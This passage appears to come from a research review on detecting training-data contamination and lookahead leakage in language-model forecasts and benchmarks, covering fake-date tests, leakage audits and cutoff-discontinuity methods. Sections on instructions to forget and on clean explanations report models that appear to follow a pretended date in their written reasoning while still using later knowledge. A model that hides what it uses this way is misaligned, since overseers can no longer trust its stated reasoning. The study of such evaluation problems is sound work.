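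The headline ratings on their own predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in 2012–2023 (0.436 against 0.209), although the model could not have remembered the 2024 returns because they came after its cutoff. A simple comparison of the two periods would therefore have shown no sign of contamination. P(up) − P(down) also still predicted capital spending after the cutoff (t = 2.98), even though the differences were tiny. Memory can't explain this result, but the model may have been drawing on general knowledge of which companies invest heavily, since this regression controlled for industry but not for the individual company.

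### What a model scores without knowing the answer

A recall probe can therefore give a positive result when there is nothing to recall. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They studied 429 statements and minutes from the committee that sets US interest rates, dated 2000 to 2026. To probe recall of US economic growth, they asked whether growth was above or below 2% in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024.

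The comparison was ChronoGPT, a family of small date-limited models with one version for each year. Each question went to a version whose training ended the year before, so the answer could not have been in its training data. The family had an AUC of 0.48, and a rule that extrapolated from earlier growth had an AUC of 0.45. So far, chance (0.5) looks like a reasonable baseline.

However, single versions that answered all the questions did better. The version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64. Its training data could have included almost half of the answers, but it still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which came after its cutoff. The versions with cutoffs in 2015 and 2019 scored 0.66 and 0.70 on later quarters, although these were only 37 and 21 questions.

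A model can get an AUC above 0.5 even if it has no information about the outcomes, because a general tendency in its answers may happen to fit the period. For example, it may tend to answer "above" for later dates when later years include more strong quarters.

The table shows the results for seven modern open models on the same questions, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column compares them with the ChronoGPT version whose training data runs to the end of 2024, by which time nearly all of the outcomes had occurred.

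| Model | AUC | Difference from versions that could not know | Difference from the 2024 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | +0.17 (0.00 to 0.33) | +0.02 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | +0.28 (0.13 to 0.41) | +0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | +0.31 (0.14 to 0.47) | +0.16 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | +0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) | +0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
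| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 | +0.30 (0.15 to 0.45) | +0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.75 | +0.27 (0.11 to 0.41) | +0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.50) | +0.19 (0.04 to 0.32) |

After a correction for seven comparisons, only Qwen2.5-1.5B's difference in the third column loses significance. Its 0.66 is barely above the figure for the 2011 version of ChronoGPT. None of the differences in the last column is significant after the correction, so the study doesn't establish that the modern models recall more than a small model trained on the same years.

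Most of the modern models are also larger than ChronoGPT, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained differently, so some of their lead could reflect better guessing. Arunkumar and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each date-limited version's scores on quarters before and after its own cutoff. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and all the intervals included zero. With so few quarters, the comparison could neither confirm nor exclude memory in the small models.

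A second probe shows that comparing a model's score with chance can be very misleading. Arunkumar and colleagues gave the models the dates of 74 interest rate changes and asked whether the committee had raised or lowered the rate. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.95, which on its own looks like near-perfect recall. But DatedGPT, another family of date-limited models, scored 0.79 on 31 of these changes using only versions whose training data could not have included the answers, and nobody knows how. The researchers draw no conclusion from this probe, although Qwen2.5-14B may well have memorized many of the decisions.

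Recall probes should also be given to a model that cannot know the outcomes, as a clean reference. The test used by Gao and colleagues has no such reference. It lets the model answer "unknown", which guards against some guessing but doesn't show how well a model with no knowledge of the outcomes would have done by guessing.

### Exact counts and a forecast comparison

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared the recall probe with two other ways of detecting contamination. One was to search for the committee's documents in OLMo-2's searchable pretraining corpus. Because the committee repeats sentences from one statement to the next, they searched only for 14-word passages that had not appeared in an earlier document, up to three per document. They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 onwards. The latest document they found was the statement of November 2, 2022, about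 a year before the model's stated cutoff of December 2023.

These counts allow a rare check of a membership test, Min-K%, against actual training data. Among documents of the same type and year, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.54 for telling documents that were in the corpus from those that were not, which is indistinguishable from chance. Its AUC across all documents was higher, at 0.77, because Min-K% is good at telling statements from minutes, and 183 of the 189 statements up to 2022 were in the corpus, compared with only 69 of the 183 minutes.

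The researchers then looked for contamination in the forecasts themselves. Each model rated the committee's documents on five points, such as the risk of inflation, and a statistical system combined the ratings with economic data to estimate growth in the current quarter. If a modern model retains information about later events, its ratings might produce more accurate estimates than the date-limited family's ratings do. The researchers call the percentage reduction in typical error the lookahead premium.

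For growth, the premiums ranged from −0.9% to +3.4%, and none was significant. But with 150 estimates covering 50 quarters, the comparison could not reliably detect premiums smaller than about 9% to 13%. The result also depended heavily on two turbulent years, since excluding 2021 made all the premiums negative and excluding 2020 left none negative. Even before any ratings were added, the system was slightly less accurate than the average of past growth, so it was poorly suited to detecting small improvements. A researcher who saw only this comparison might wrongly conclude that the models were uncontaminated.

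### Fake dates

Other tests change the prompt and check whether the forecast changes when it shouldn't. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gives a model two prompts with the same interest rate (3.0%), growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). In one prompt today's date is May 15, 2005, when these were the real US figures, and in the other it is February 15, 2030. Both prompts forbid the model from using knowledge of the world after May 15, 2002, and ask for the interest rate a year ahead.

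A model that followed the instruction would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be the same. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per prompt for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, covering inflation, growth and the interest rate. All three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed the test for all three variables.

The failures were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 combined weak growth and low interest rates with fairly high inflation. With the real date, the models usually interpreted these figures as the start of a recession, while with the fake date they put more emphasis on inflation. For May 2021, they forecast higher growth with the real date because they identified the recovery from Covid-19.

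But someone in November 2008 could also have recognised a recession. The model broke the rule against using knowledge from after November 2005, but that doesn't show it knew what happened in 2009. A second version of the test moves the knowledge limit to the forecast date, so the model may use everything known by November 2008. This gives it plenty of background for the real date and almost none for 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev call this difference context bias. It isn't knowledge of the outcome, but it makes it harder to estimate how well the model will forecast next year, when it will have less background.

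A model's explanation occasionally shows that the model already knows the outcome. In a forecast dated August 15, 2008, Qwen3 Instruct cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Such cases were rare among the answers the researchers read. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often sounded like sensible reasoning from the figures in the prompt, and the only reason to suspect that the model knew the outcome was that its answer differed under the fake date.

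The test also assumes that changing the date has no other effect. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev raised the knowledge limit to August 2025 and varied the fake date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less than they had between real and fake dates. Qwen3 Instruct's growth forecasts varied with the month, but large differences remained when the researchers compared the same month in both years.

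### Hidden names

Testers sometimes remove names and dates from a text so that the model can't connect it with what it remembers. Sarkar and Vafa tested GPT-4 this way on text from investor calls. The model still identified the company in 70% of 100 calls when they removed its name, and in 61% when they also removed its products. Longer excerpts made a company easier to identify. In another 1,000 calls with the years and months removed, the correlation between the model's guess of the year and the true year was 0.79.

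Masking can also remove information that a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome would use. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" may mean different things for a manufacturer and a technology company. If accuracy drops after masking, it could be because the model can no longer recall the outcome or because it lacks context it needs for the forecast.

Masking can even raise accuracy. Glasserman and Lin, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, found that removing company names from headlines improved a trading strategy based on GPT's ratings during the period its training covered. The model's general associations with a company had apparently distorted its ratings of the news more than its memory of later events had improved them. Comparing masked and unmasked texts therefore measures the net result of several effects, so finding no difference would not rule out contamination.

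### Instructions to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The researchers told each model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and compared its Brier scores on the two sets. They reasoned that the scores should be about equal if the instruction worked.

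On average, the instruction closed 48% of the gap between the sets. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the gap either. The gap was larger in the three reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering, than in the other six. It averaged 0.086 versus 0.064 with direct answers, and 0.097 versus 0.067 with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues think that reasoning training rewards models for reaching the right answer while appearing to follow instructions. They did not test this explanation, and with only three reasoning models the difference could be due to the choice of models.

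A model can fail to ignore an outcome only if it knows the outcome. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for leakage under a pretended date, checks for this knowledge first. For example, one test asks a model, without any restriction, for a technology company's share price on a certain day. If the model answers correctly, the test asks it to pretend that the date is a year earlier and to predict the same price. A prediction within 3% of the true price counts as a leak. Another test asks for the exact dates of unforeseeable events. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic leaked under every kind of prompt tested.

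Checking first whether a model knows an outcome makes a leak easier to interpret, but it excludes cases in which the model has only a vague impression of the outcome. Zhang and Stadie's arithmetic suggests that such an impression can still greatly improve a Brier score.

### Could recent knowledge explain the gap?

Li and colleagues' comparison does not separate the effect of memory from the effect of forecasting further ahead. The earlier questions had all resolved by about April 2024, roughly 15 months after the pretended date, while the later ones resolved in 2025, at least two years after it. Forecasting further ahead is usually harder, so even a model that used no knowledge from after the pretended date would probably score worse on the later questions.

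Li and colleagues compared the models with Metaculus's human forecasters to check whether the later questions were harder. The humans' early forecasts had Brier scores of 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second, a much smaller difference than the models'. But the people forecasting in 2025 could read that year's news, whereas the models had only what they had learned in training, so the later questions may still have been harder for the models.

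A better check compares two models on the same questions. Li and colleagues used questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. By their account, DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered this period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek had the better Brier score (0.136 against 0.204). On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek's lead on the earlier questions was probably not due to greater skill. The difficulty of the questions can't explain the lead either, because both models answered the same ones.

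Recency could still explain part of the lead. Training data that run to the end of 2024 include the outcomes, but also the news from October and November that made some of them likely. For example, Li and colleagues asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025. One model gave a probability of 45% and cited a report from November 25, 2024 that a deal was close. The ceasefire began two days later. The model had been told to use only knowledge from before 2023. It used later news, but apparently not the outcome.

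In both cases the instruction has failed, so Li and colleagues' advice against relying on it is sound. Their comparison can't establish how much of the remaining 52% comes from remembered outcomes. The shape of the decline is more useful for this, because fading background knowledge should worsen scores gradually, while missing outcomes should worsen them suddenly at the cutoff. Li and colleagues report jumps in the Brier score of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, each near the model's cutoff. This favours remembered outcomes as the explanation, though a steep slope could look the same in quarterly averages. The cutoffs are also uncertain, since the paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as January 2025 in this check and December 2024 elsewhere.

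### Auditing the reasons a model gives

The tests so far look at answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* looks at the explanation that a model writes for its forecast. The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the explanation into single factual claims.
2. The auditor searches for the date on which each claim first became public, and counts a claim as leaked if that date is after the as-of date.
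3. The auditor gives each claim a weight according to how much it affected the forecast.
4. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total weight.

In symbols, the rate is

Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i leaked and 0 if it did not, and φᵢ is the claim's Shapley value. This is a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors. To compute it, the auditor adds the claims one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each claim changes the forecast's score when it arrives.

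Suppose a model forecasts, as of January 2023, that a country will enter a recession that year. It claims that banks were tightening credit in late 2022 (claim A) and that output fell in the second half of 2023 (claim B, a leak). Compared with a forecast that uses neither claim, A alone improves the score by 0.10, B alone by 0.40, and both together by 0.45. A adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.075. B adds 0.40 or 0.35, so its value is 0.375. The leakage rate is 0.375/0.45, or 83%, although only half of the claims leaked. With 20 claims there are more than a million possible subsets, so the researchers estimate the values from a sample.

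The audit covered 2,769 yes-or-no questions, of which 1,942 had resolved before the cutoffs of the three models tested and 827 after them. When the prompt only stated the as-of date, the leakage rates on the earlier questions were 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the later questions they were 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The audit therefore produces few false positives, and those came mostly from invented claims about the future.

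The rates were much higher on some specialised tasks. In one, Qwen3.5-35B had to rank shares, as of December 1, 2019, by their returns over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. Its leakage rate was 26.0%, and its rankings scored 0.704 on a scale where random ranking gives 0.5. After the model reviewed its own answers for leaks, the rate fell to 10.3% and the score to 0.602. For predictions of US Supreme Court decisions, the same review barely changed the score (0.815 to 0.813). This fits the researchers' expectation that leaked knowledge matters less when earlier rulings are a good guide.

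### When a clean explanation hides a leak

The audit can detect later knowledge only if a model writes it down. Li and colleagues also examined written reasoning, using GPT-4o to check it for references to events after the pretended date. GPT-4o found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the other models'. Yet the reasoning models had the larger gap in Brier scores. Checking errors probably don't explain this, since GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a small sample. The results suggest that a model's explanation can keep to the pretended date while its probability still reflects later information.

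The audit's own results on the large set of questions may show the same pattern. When Qwen3.5-35B reviewed its answers, its leakage rate fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score hardly changed (0.195 to 0.201). Kimi K2.5's leakage rate fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, and its Brier score stayed at 0.132. The leaked claims may have had little effect on the scores, or the models may have stopped mentioning what they knew but continued to use it.

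Shapley weights can't distinguish these explanations. To calculate them, the researchers run the same model repeatedly with different subsets of its claims. The model has its memory in every run, including the one with no claims. If that memory alone moves the forecast from 40% to 70%, the improvement is part of the starting point and no claim gets credit for it. If every claim came from before the as-of date, the leakage rate would be zero, whatever the model had memorized.

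The same difficulty affects TimeSPEC, a forecasting system the researchers built around the audit. It searches for older sources, discards leaked claims and writes a final forecast using only the question and the claims that passed. The researchers present this as a way to keep unchecked memory out of the forecast. But a language model still writes the forecast, and any knowledge of the outcome in its parameters remains after leaked claims are removed from its prompt.

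## Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

A model can use memorized information without mentioning it in its explanations, so checking the explanations would miss it. Comparing scores can still detect it, because memorized information raises the score whether or not the model mentions it. Models often score lower on items dated after their training cutoff than on earlier ones. Researchers call this post-cutoff decay, and many interpret it as a sign that the earlier items, or their outcomes, were in the training data.

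The comparison needs only a set of dated items and a cutoff date, and testers use it to detect both kinds of contamination. A drop in scores after the cutoff suggests benchmark contamination if the items are programming problems and temporal contamination if they are forecasting questions. Two papers from 2026 dispute how strong this evidence is.

### The cutoff as a natural experiment

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but none of ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed this up on a larger scale. Ideally, a developer would choose at random which problems to train a model on. Nobody had done that for GPT-4, but its training cutoff created a natural experiment by separating older problems, which it had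 probably seen, from newer ones, which it probably had not.

Roberts and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021, on about 8,100 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and 837 maths puzzles from a similar site, Project Euler. A drop in scores after the cutoff could just mean that newer problems were harder, so they also counted how often each problem's name appeared in public code on GitHub. If a model had learned from that code, it should do better on problems whose names appeared more often, but only if those problems dated from before the cutoff.

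GPT-4 showed this pattern. Among Codeforces problems of equal difficulty, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5% on older problems and 0.0% on newer ones. The figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo were 2.5% and 1.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a 2024 conference talk, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues concluded that both sites had probably contaminated GPT-4.

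Project Euler puzzles usually require a program, but Roberts and colleagues asked the models for only the final number. Neither model solved any of the 72 puzzles from after the cutoff. GPT-4 did solve some of the older ones, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation, since it's hard to see how else it could have found the answers.

The Codeforces result is less certain because the problems changed over time. The median input in the public test cases grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Roberts and colleagues accept that such shifts occur in any collection built up over the years, but argue that the effect on GPT-4 was too large to be explained this way. However, a separate memory check did not support contamination as the explanation, since the models were no better at recalling the titles of widely copied problems than those of rarely copied ones.

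*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison routine by collecting problems from three contest sites as they appeared and recording the date of each, so testers can score any model on problems newer than its cutoff. The first 511 problems date from May 2023 to May 2024. The main score, pass@1, is the share of attempts in which a model's program passes all the tests.

Several models' scores dropped sharply. One DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters scored about 60% on problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September, the month of its release. Codestral, a coding model, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4o's scores also fell around its stated cutoff. Jain and colleagues took all these drops as evidence of likely contamination.

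Two findings besides the drops themselves suggested contamination. The drops occurred mainly on problems from one site, LeetCode, while scores on another, AtCoder, stayed fairly stable. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, had no comparable drop on the same LeetCode problems. If the newer problems had been harder, those models should have done worse too.

Researchers still use the simple before-and-after comparison. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of less common programming languages, GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell were low and stable, which the researchers attribute to how little of those languages the training data contain, though low scores also have little room to fall.

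Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AntiLeakBench* that a new date doesn't guarantee new content, because websites republish old exam questions and coding problems. Such items would make the drop in scores after the cutoff look too small. They therefore ask about facts that changed after the cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and supply a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. Most of the 12 models they tested did worse on facts from after their cutoffs, which Wu and colleagues attribute to likely contamination of the earlier questions. But scores could also fall without any leaked test items, because the article for a later question contradicts what the model learned in training, and some models may give the outdated answer.

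### The same papers, different questions

Zhang and colleagues showed that decay can depend on how the questions are written. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from 1,098 mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions, each with a single definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach. The papers appeared over a 26-month period that included the training cutoffs of all eight models tested. Models probably train on many such papers, so decay seemed likely.

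On average, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher after the cutoff (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). It rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The exceptions were both in mathematics, where accuracy fell by 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B and by 3.5 for o3-mini. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 16 results were independent, even though the models answered the same questions.

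The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of these papers by masking five terms in each abstract. The table gives the change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points, for the three models that answered both kinds of question.

| Model | Generated questions, physics | Generated questions, mathematics | Fill-in-the-blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
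| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |

The signs differ as the researchers expected, but the drops in the last column are very small. The test has 2,000 blanks, five in each of 400 abstracts. If half of them fell on each side of a cutoff, and a model filled in 40% correctly, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. None of the three drops is much larger than that. Llama 4 Scout even improved slightly by one measure of word overlap. Three older models had larger drops, between 3.5 and 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers.

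Rewriting existing questions had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithm would still solve them. For instance, a problem about two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown decay on the originals but no clear decay on the reworded versions.

The results were more mixed for multiple-choice questions about news events listed on Wikipedia. Rewording shrank GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop from 2.7 points to 0.6 and turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 into a rise of 2.8. But GPT-4o-mini still dropped 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 on the original questions. A model that has learned what happened should be able to answer however the question is worded, so rewording is unlikely to remove a drop caused by knowledge of events.

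To look for the cause, the researchers took 40 papers that are certainly in the training data of OLMo-2-7B. For each question, they ranked 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. Part of this difference is expected, because a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract word for word.

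Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that a model whose accuracy doesn't decay after the cutoff is uncontaminated. Their results fit two situations. The model may have trained on a paper without gaining any advantage on a question derived from it, in which case its score isn't inflated, as the lack of decay suggests. Or it may have gained an advantage that something else hides. The researchers suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which make questions easier. That would explain why accuracy rose after the cutoff, and it could also cancel out a real decay.

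### Decay where nothing can have leaked

Zhang and Stadie found the opposite error in forecasting, where a comparison by date can suggest a leak that doesn't exist. They took prediction-market questions from ForecastBench and kept, for each of five models, only those that resolved at least 30 days after that model's stated training cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the scores, as an auditor would with questions from before and after a cutoff.

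They scored each forecast against the crowd's:

s = (c − y)² − (p − y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability recorded before the question resolved, p is the model's probability, and y is the outcome (1 or 0). The score is positive if the model's Brier score is lower (better) than the crowd's. If the crowd gives 60% to an event that happens and the model gives 70%, the score is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) scored significantly higher on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who didn't know about the filter would have concluded that all four had a leak. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which could be chance.

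Recency explains how a model can fall further behind the crowd over time even if it has not memorised any outcomes. It also complicated Li and colleagues' comparison. A model trained on data up to December has much of the information relevant to a question that resolves in January. By July, that information is half a year out of date, while the crowd has kept reading the news.

MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie used only questions from that period, March to July 2026, for all five models, every gap fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This shows that the gaps came from the length of the period, not from differences between the models. It doesn't fully prove that recency was the cause, because the effect of a gradual change in the kinds of questions could also disappear over a shorter period. In either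 case, an auditor could find a gap of 0.05 without any leak.

The argument also depends on the stated cutoffs, which are sometimes wrong. But if one of the five had been much too early, that model's gap would probably have remained in the common period.

### Why more scores do not help

Zhang and Stadie also proved that no number of backtest scores can reveal how much a leak has inflated them. Let g be the number of days from the cutoff to a question's resolution, so that g is negative for questions that may have leaked. The model's average error at each date is

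m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

where m₀ is the honest error, meaning the error the model would have made with legitimate knowledge only, and L is the reduction due to leaked information. (In the full version, all three also depend on how difficult the question is.) The proof assumes that L is never negative before the cutoff and is zero after it. It assumes nothing about how m₀ changes over time, because recency can take any shape. The inflation B is the average of L over the questions from before the cutoff.

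A backtest shows m but not m₀ or L. Suppose the average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.12. Perhaps the honest error was also 0.12 and nothing leaked. Or perhaps the honest error was 0.20 and leaked information removed 0.08 of it. Both accounts fit every recorded forecast and outcome equally well, and so does any other honest error from 0.12 up to 1, the worst possible Brier score. The scores therefore allow any value in the range

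0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − (average error before the cutoff)

which in this example is 0 to 0.88. Scoring more questions would measure the 0.12 more precisely but would not help to divide it between honest error and leak. Scores from after the cutoff do show the honest error, but only for that period, and the honest error may have been different earlier.

The top of this range is unrealistic because it would require a model that is always certain and always wrong. A tester could reasonably assume that an uncontaminated model does at least as well as answering 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The range then shrinks to between 0 and 0.13, which still includes both zero inflation and inflation larger than the measured error.

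The theorem also means that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leaks. If the older questions were harder, a leak could have exactly offset the difference. To estimate how much a leak inflated the score, a tester needs information from outside the backtest that bounds the error the model would have made without the leak.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

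One source of such information is the cutoff date itself. Because legitimate knowledge fades gradually, the sudden jumps in error that Li and colleagues saw near two models' cutoffs pointed to remembered outcomes. Economists have a formal method for measuring such a jump, called regression discontinuity. It has four steps:

1. Arrange the questions by how many days before or after the cutoff they resolved.
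2. Keep those within a window, such as 90 days on either side.
3. Fit a separate line to the model's errors on each side.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff and measure the vertical distance between them.

Suppose a model's average error rises steadily from 0.12 three months before the cutoff to 0.15 just before it, jumps to 0.20 just after it, and then rises steadily to 0.23 over the next three months. The average is 0.135 before the cutoff and 0.215 after, a gap of 0.08. Only 0.05 of that gap comes from the jump at the cutoff. The other 0.03 comes from the steady rise of 0.01 a month on both sides of the cutoff, which can be explained without a leak.

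The method assumes that, without leakage, the model's error would not jump at the cutoff. This assumption would fail if, for example, a forecasting site began to accept a much harder kind of question that month. Testers can look for such problems by repeating the measurement at placebo dates, when no model's training ended. They also need to know the cutoff to within about a month, because a wrong date mixes leaked and clean questions on one side and makes the jump harder to detect.

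Even with the right cutoff date, the jump in error may be too small. People take time to write about an event, and developers take time to collect that writing, so the training data may contain little about the last few weeks before the cutoff. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff, such as an election with an overwhelming favourite, are also practically decided before it, which keeps the error after the cutoff low. But experiments with planted leaks show that training on outcomes can make a model worse at later questions, which can enlarge the jump.

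The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To correct the score for an entire backtest, a tester would have to extend the line from the clean side back over months or years and assume its shape. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, the implied correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172 depending on the curve and the period, so they report only the jump.

### Using a clean comparison model

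The other approach uses a second model that could not have learned any of the outcomes. Its scores show how much the change in date alone affects performance, and subtracting that change leaves the leak. This is called difference-in-differences. In another invented example:

| | Error before the cutoff | Error after the cutoff | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model under test | 0.14 | 0.22 | +0.08 |
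| Clean comparison model | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.03 |

The estimated inflation is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. Adding it to the measured error of 0.14 gives a corrected error of 0.19 on the earlier questions. The comparison model doesn't have to be as good as the model under test, since a constant difference in skill cancels out. Before subtracting, the tester should weight the questions so that the mix is the same for both models in both periods.

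The method requires that, without leakage, the two models' errors would have changed by the same amount. This is hard to arrange because the comparison model must have an earlier cutoff than the model under test to avoid leakage on the earlier questions. Its knowledge was therefore already out of date when the period began, so later questions should raise its error less. If its error stayed at 0.20 throughout, the method would attribute the whole 0.08 to leakage.

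Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with Qwen3.5-35B, a model from Alibaba. The estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the comparison model and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training ended in 2021, though neither estimate was significantly above zero. A mismatch in the other direction would hide a leak, because a comparison model that loses more freshness than the model under test makes too much of the gap look legitimate.

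Testers can partly check how well the two models are matched by using questions that resolved after both models' cutoffs. Neither model could have learned these outcomes in training, so such knowledge can't explain any change in the difference between their scores. If one model gains on the other by a steady amount each month, testers can calculate how far that trend would shift the estimate. They can't tell from this check whether the same trend held for earlier questions, whose outcomes the model under test may have known.

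A looser version allows a comparison model that has also learned the earlier outcomes, such as one with a later cutoff, as long as its own knowledge does not change at the tested date. This comparison accounts for changes in the questions, but it again measures only the jump at the cutoff and does not correct the whole score.

### Four models, each at its own cutoff

For their main test of deployed models, Zhang and Stadie compared four models with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training ended in January 2026. They measured the jump at a cutoff, which is how much a model's lead over the comparison models fell between the 90 days before the cutoff and the 90 days after it. A positive jump at a model's own cutoff, and at no other date, would suggest a leak. The last column of the table gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true jump that the test would detect 80% of the time.

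| Model | Cutoff | Jump at its own cutoff | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to +0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | −0.092 to +0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to +0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | −0.007 to +0.070 | 0.053 |

None of the four jumps was statistically significant, and the models' jumps were not significantly larger at their own cutoffs than at one another's (p = 0.53).

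A difference-in-differences test on five models also found no significant leakage. It used GPT-5 as the clean comparison model and July 2025 as the dividing date. MiniMax-M3, for example, had a significant gap of 0.039 between the earlier and later questions, but the adjusted estimate was zero. However, July 2025 is not the training cutoff of any of these models. For Qwen3.5-35B, the main target, the only documented cutoff is the year 2026, so it may have learned outcomes on both sides of the dividing date. The test could detect a leak only if it was larger on one side of that date.

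### The jump for GPT-5.5

The one positive result in forecasting came from a comparison with forecasts that couldn't contain remembered outcomes. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before its questions resolved. Zhang and Stadie took archived forecasts from two older OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, and compared them with GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions, given after the questions had resolved. GPT-5.5's lead over the archived forecasts was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its training cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

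The result is fairly robust to changes in the analysis. The jump is 0.087 with a window of 60 days on each side of the cutoff and 0.061 with 120 days. Correcting for the gradual trend in GPT-5.5's lead gives 0.074, although that trend comes only from questions after the cutoff.

A more serious concern is that some archived forecasts on late-resolving questions came from later rounds, closer to the outcome. Later forecasts are usually better, so they would shrink GPT-5.5's lead after the cutoff and could produce a jump without any leak. Zhang and Stadie therefore kept only forecasts made 10 to 75 days before the outcome, and the jump grew to 0.108. They chose this range after noticing the imbalance but before seeing how it affected the estimate. A similar imbalance probably explains a smaller jump for GPT-5.4, which disappeared once they balanced the forecasts.

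One reason for caution is that only 60 questions fall before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it. Another is that a placebo date in April 2026 also gave a significant jump of 0.030, and jumps at dates without a cutoff reached 0.048 in size. The result for GPT-5.5 is larger than any of these, but they suggest that the method sometimes produces jumps for reasons unrelated to training.

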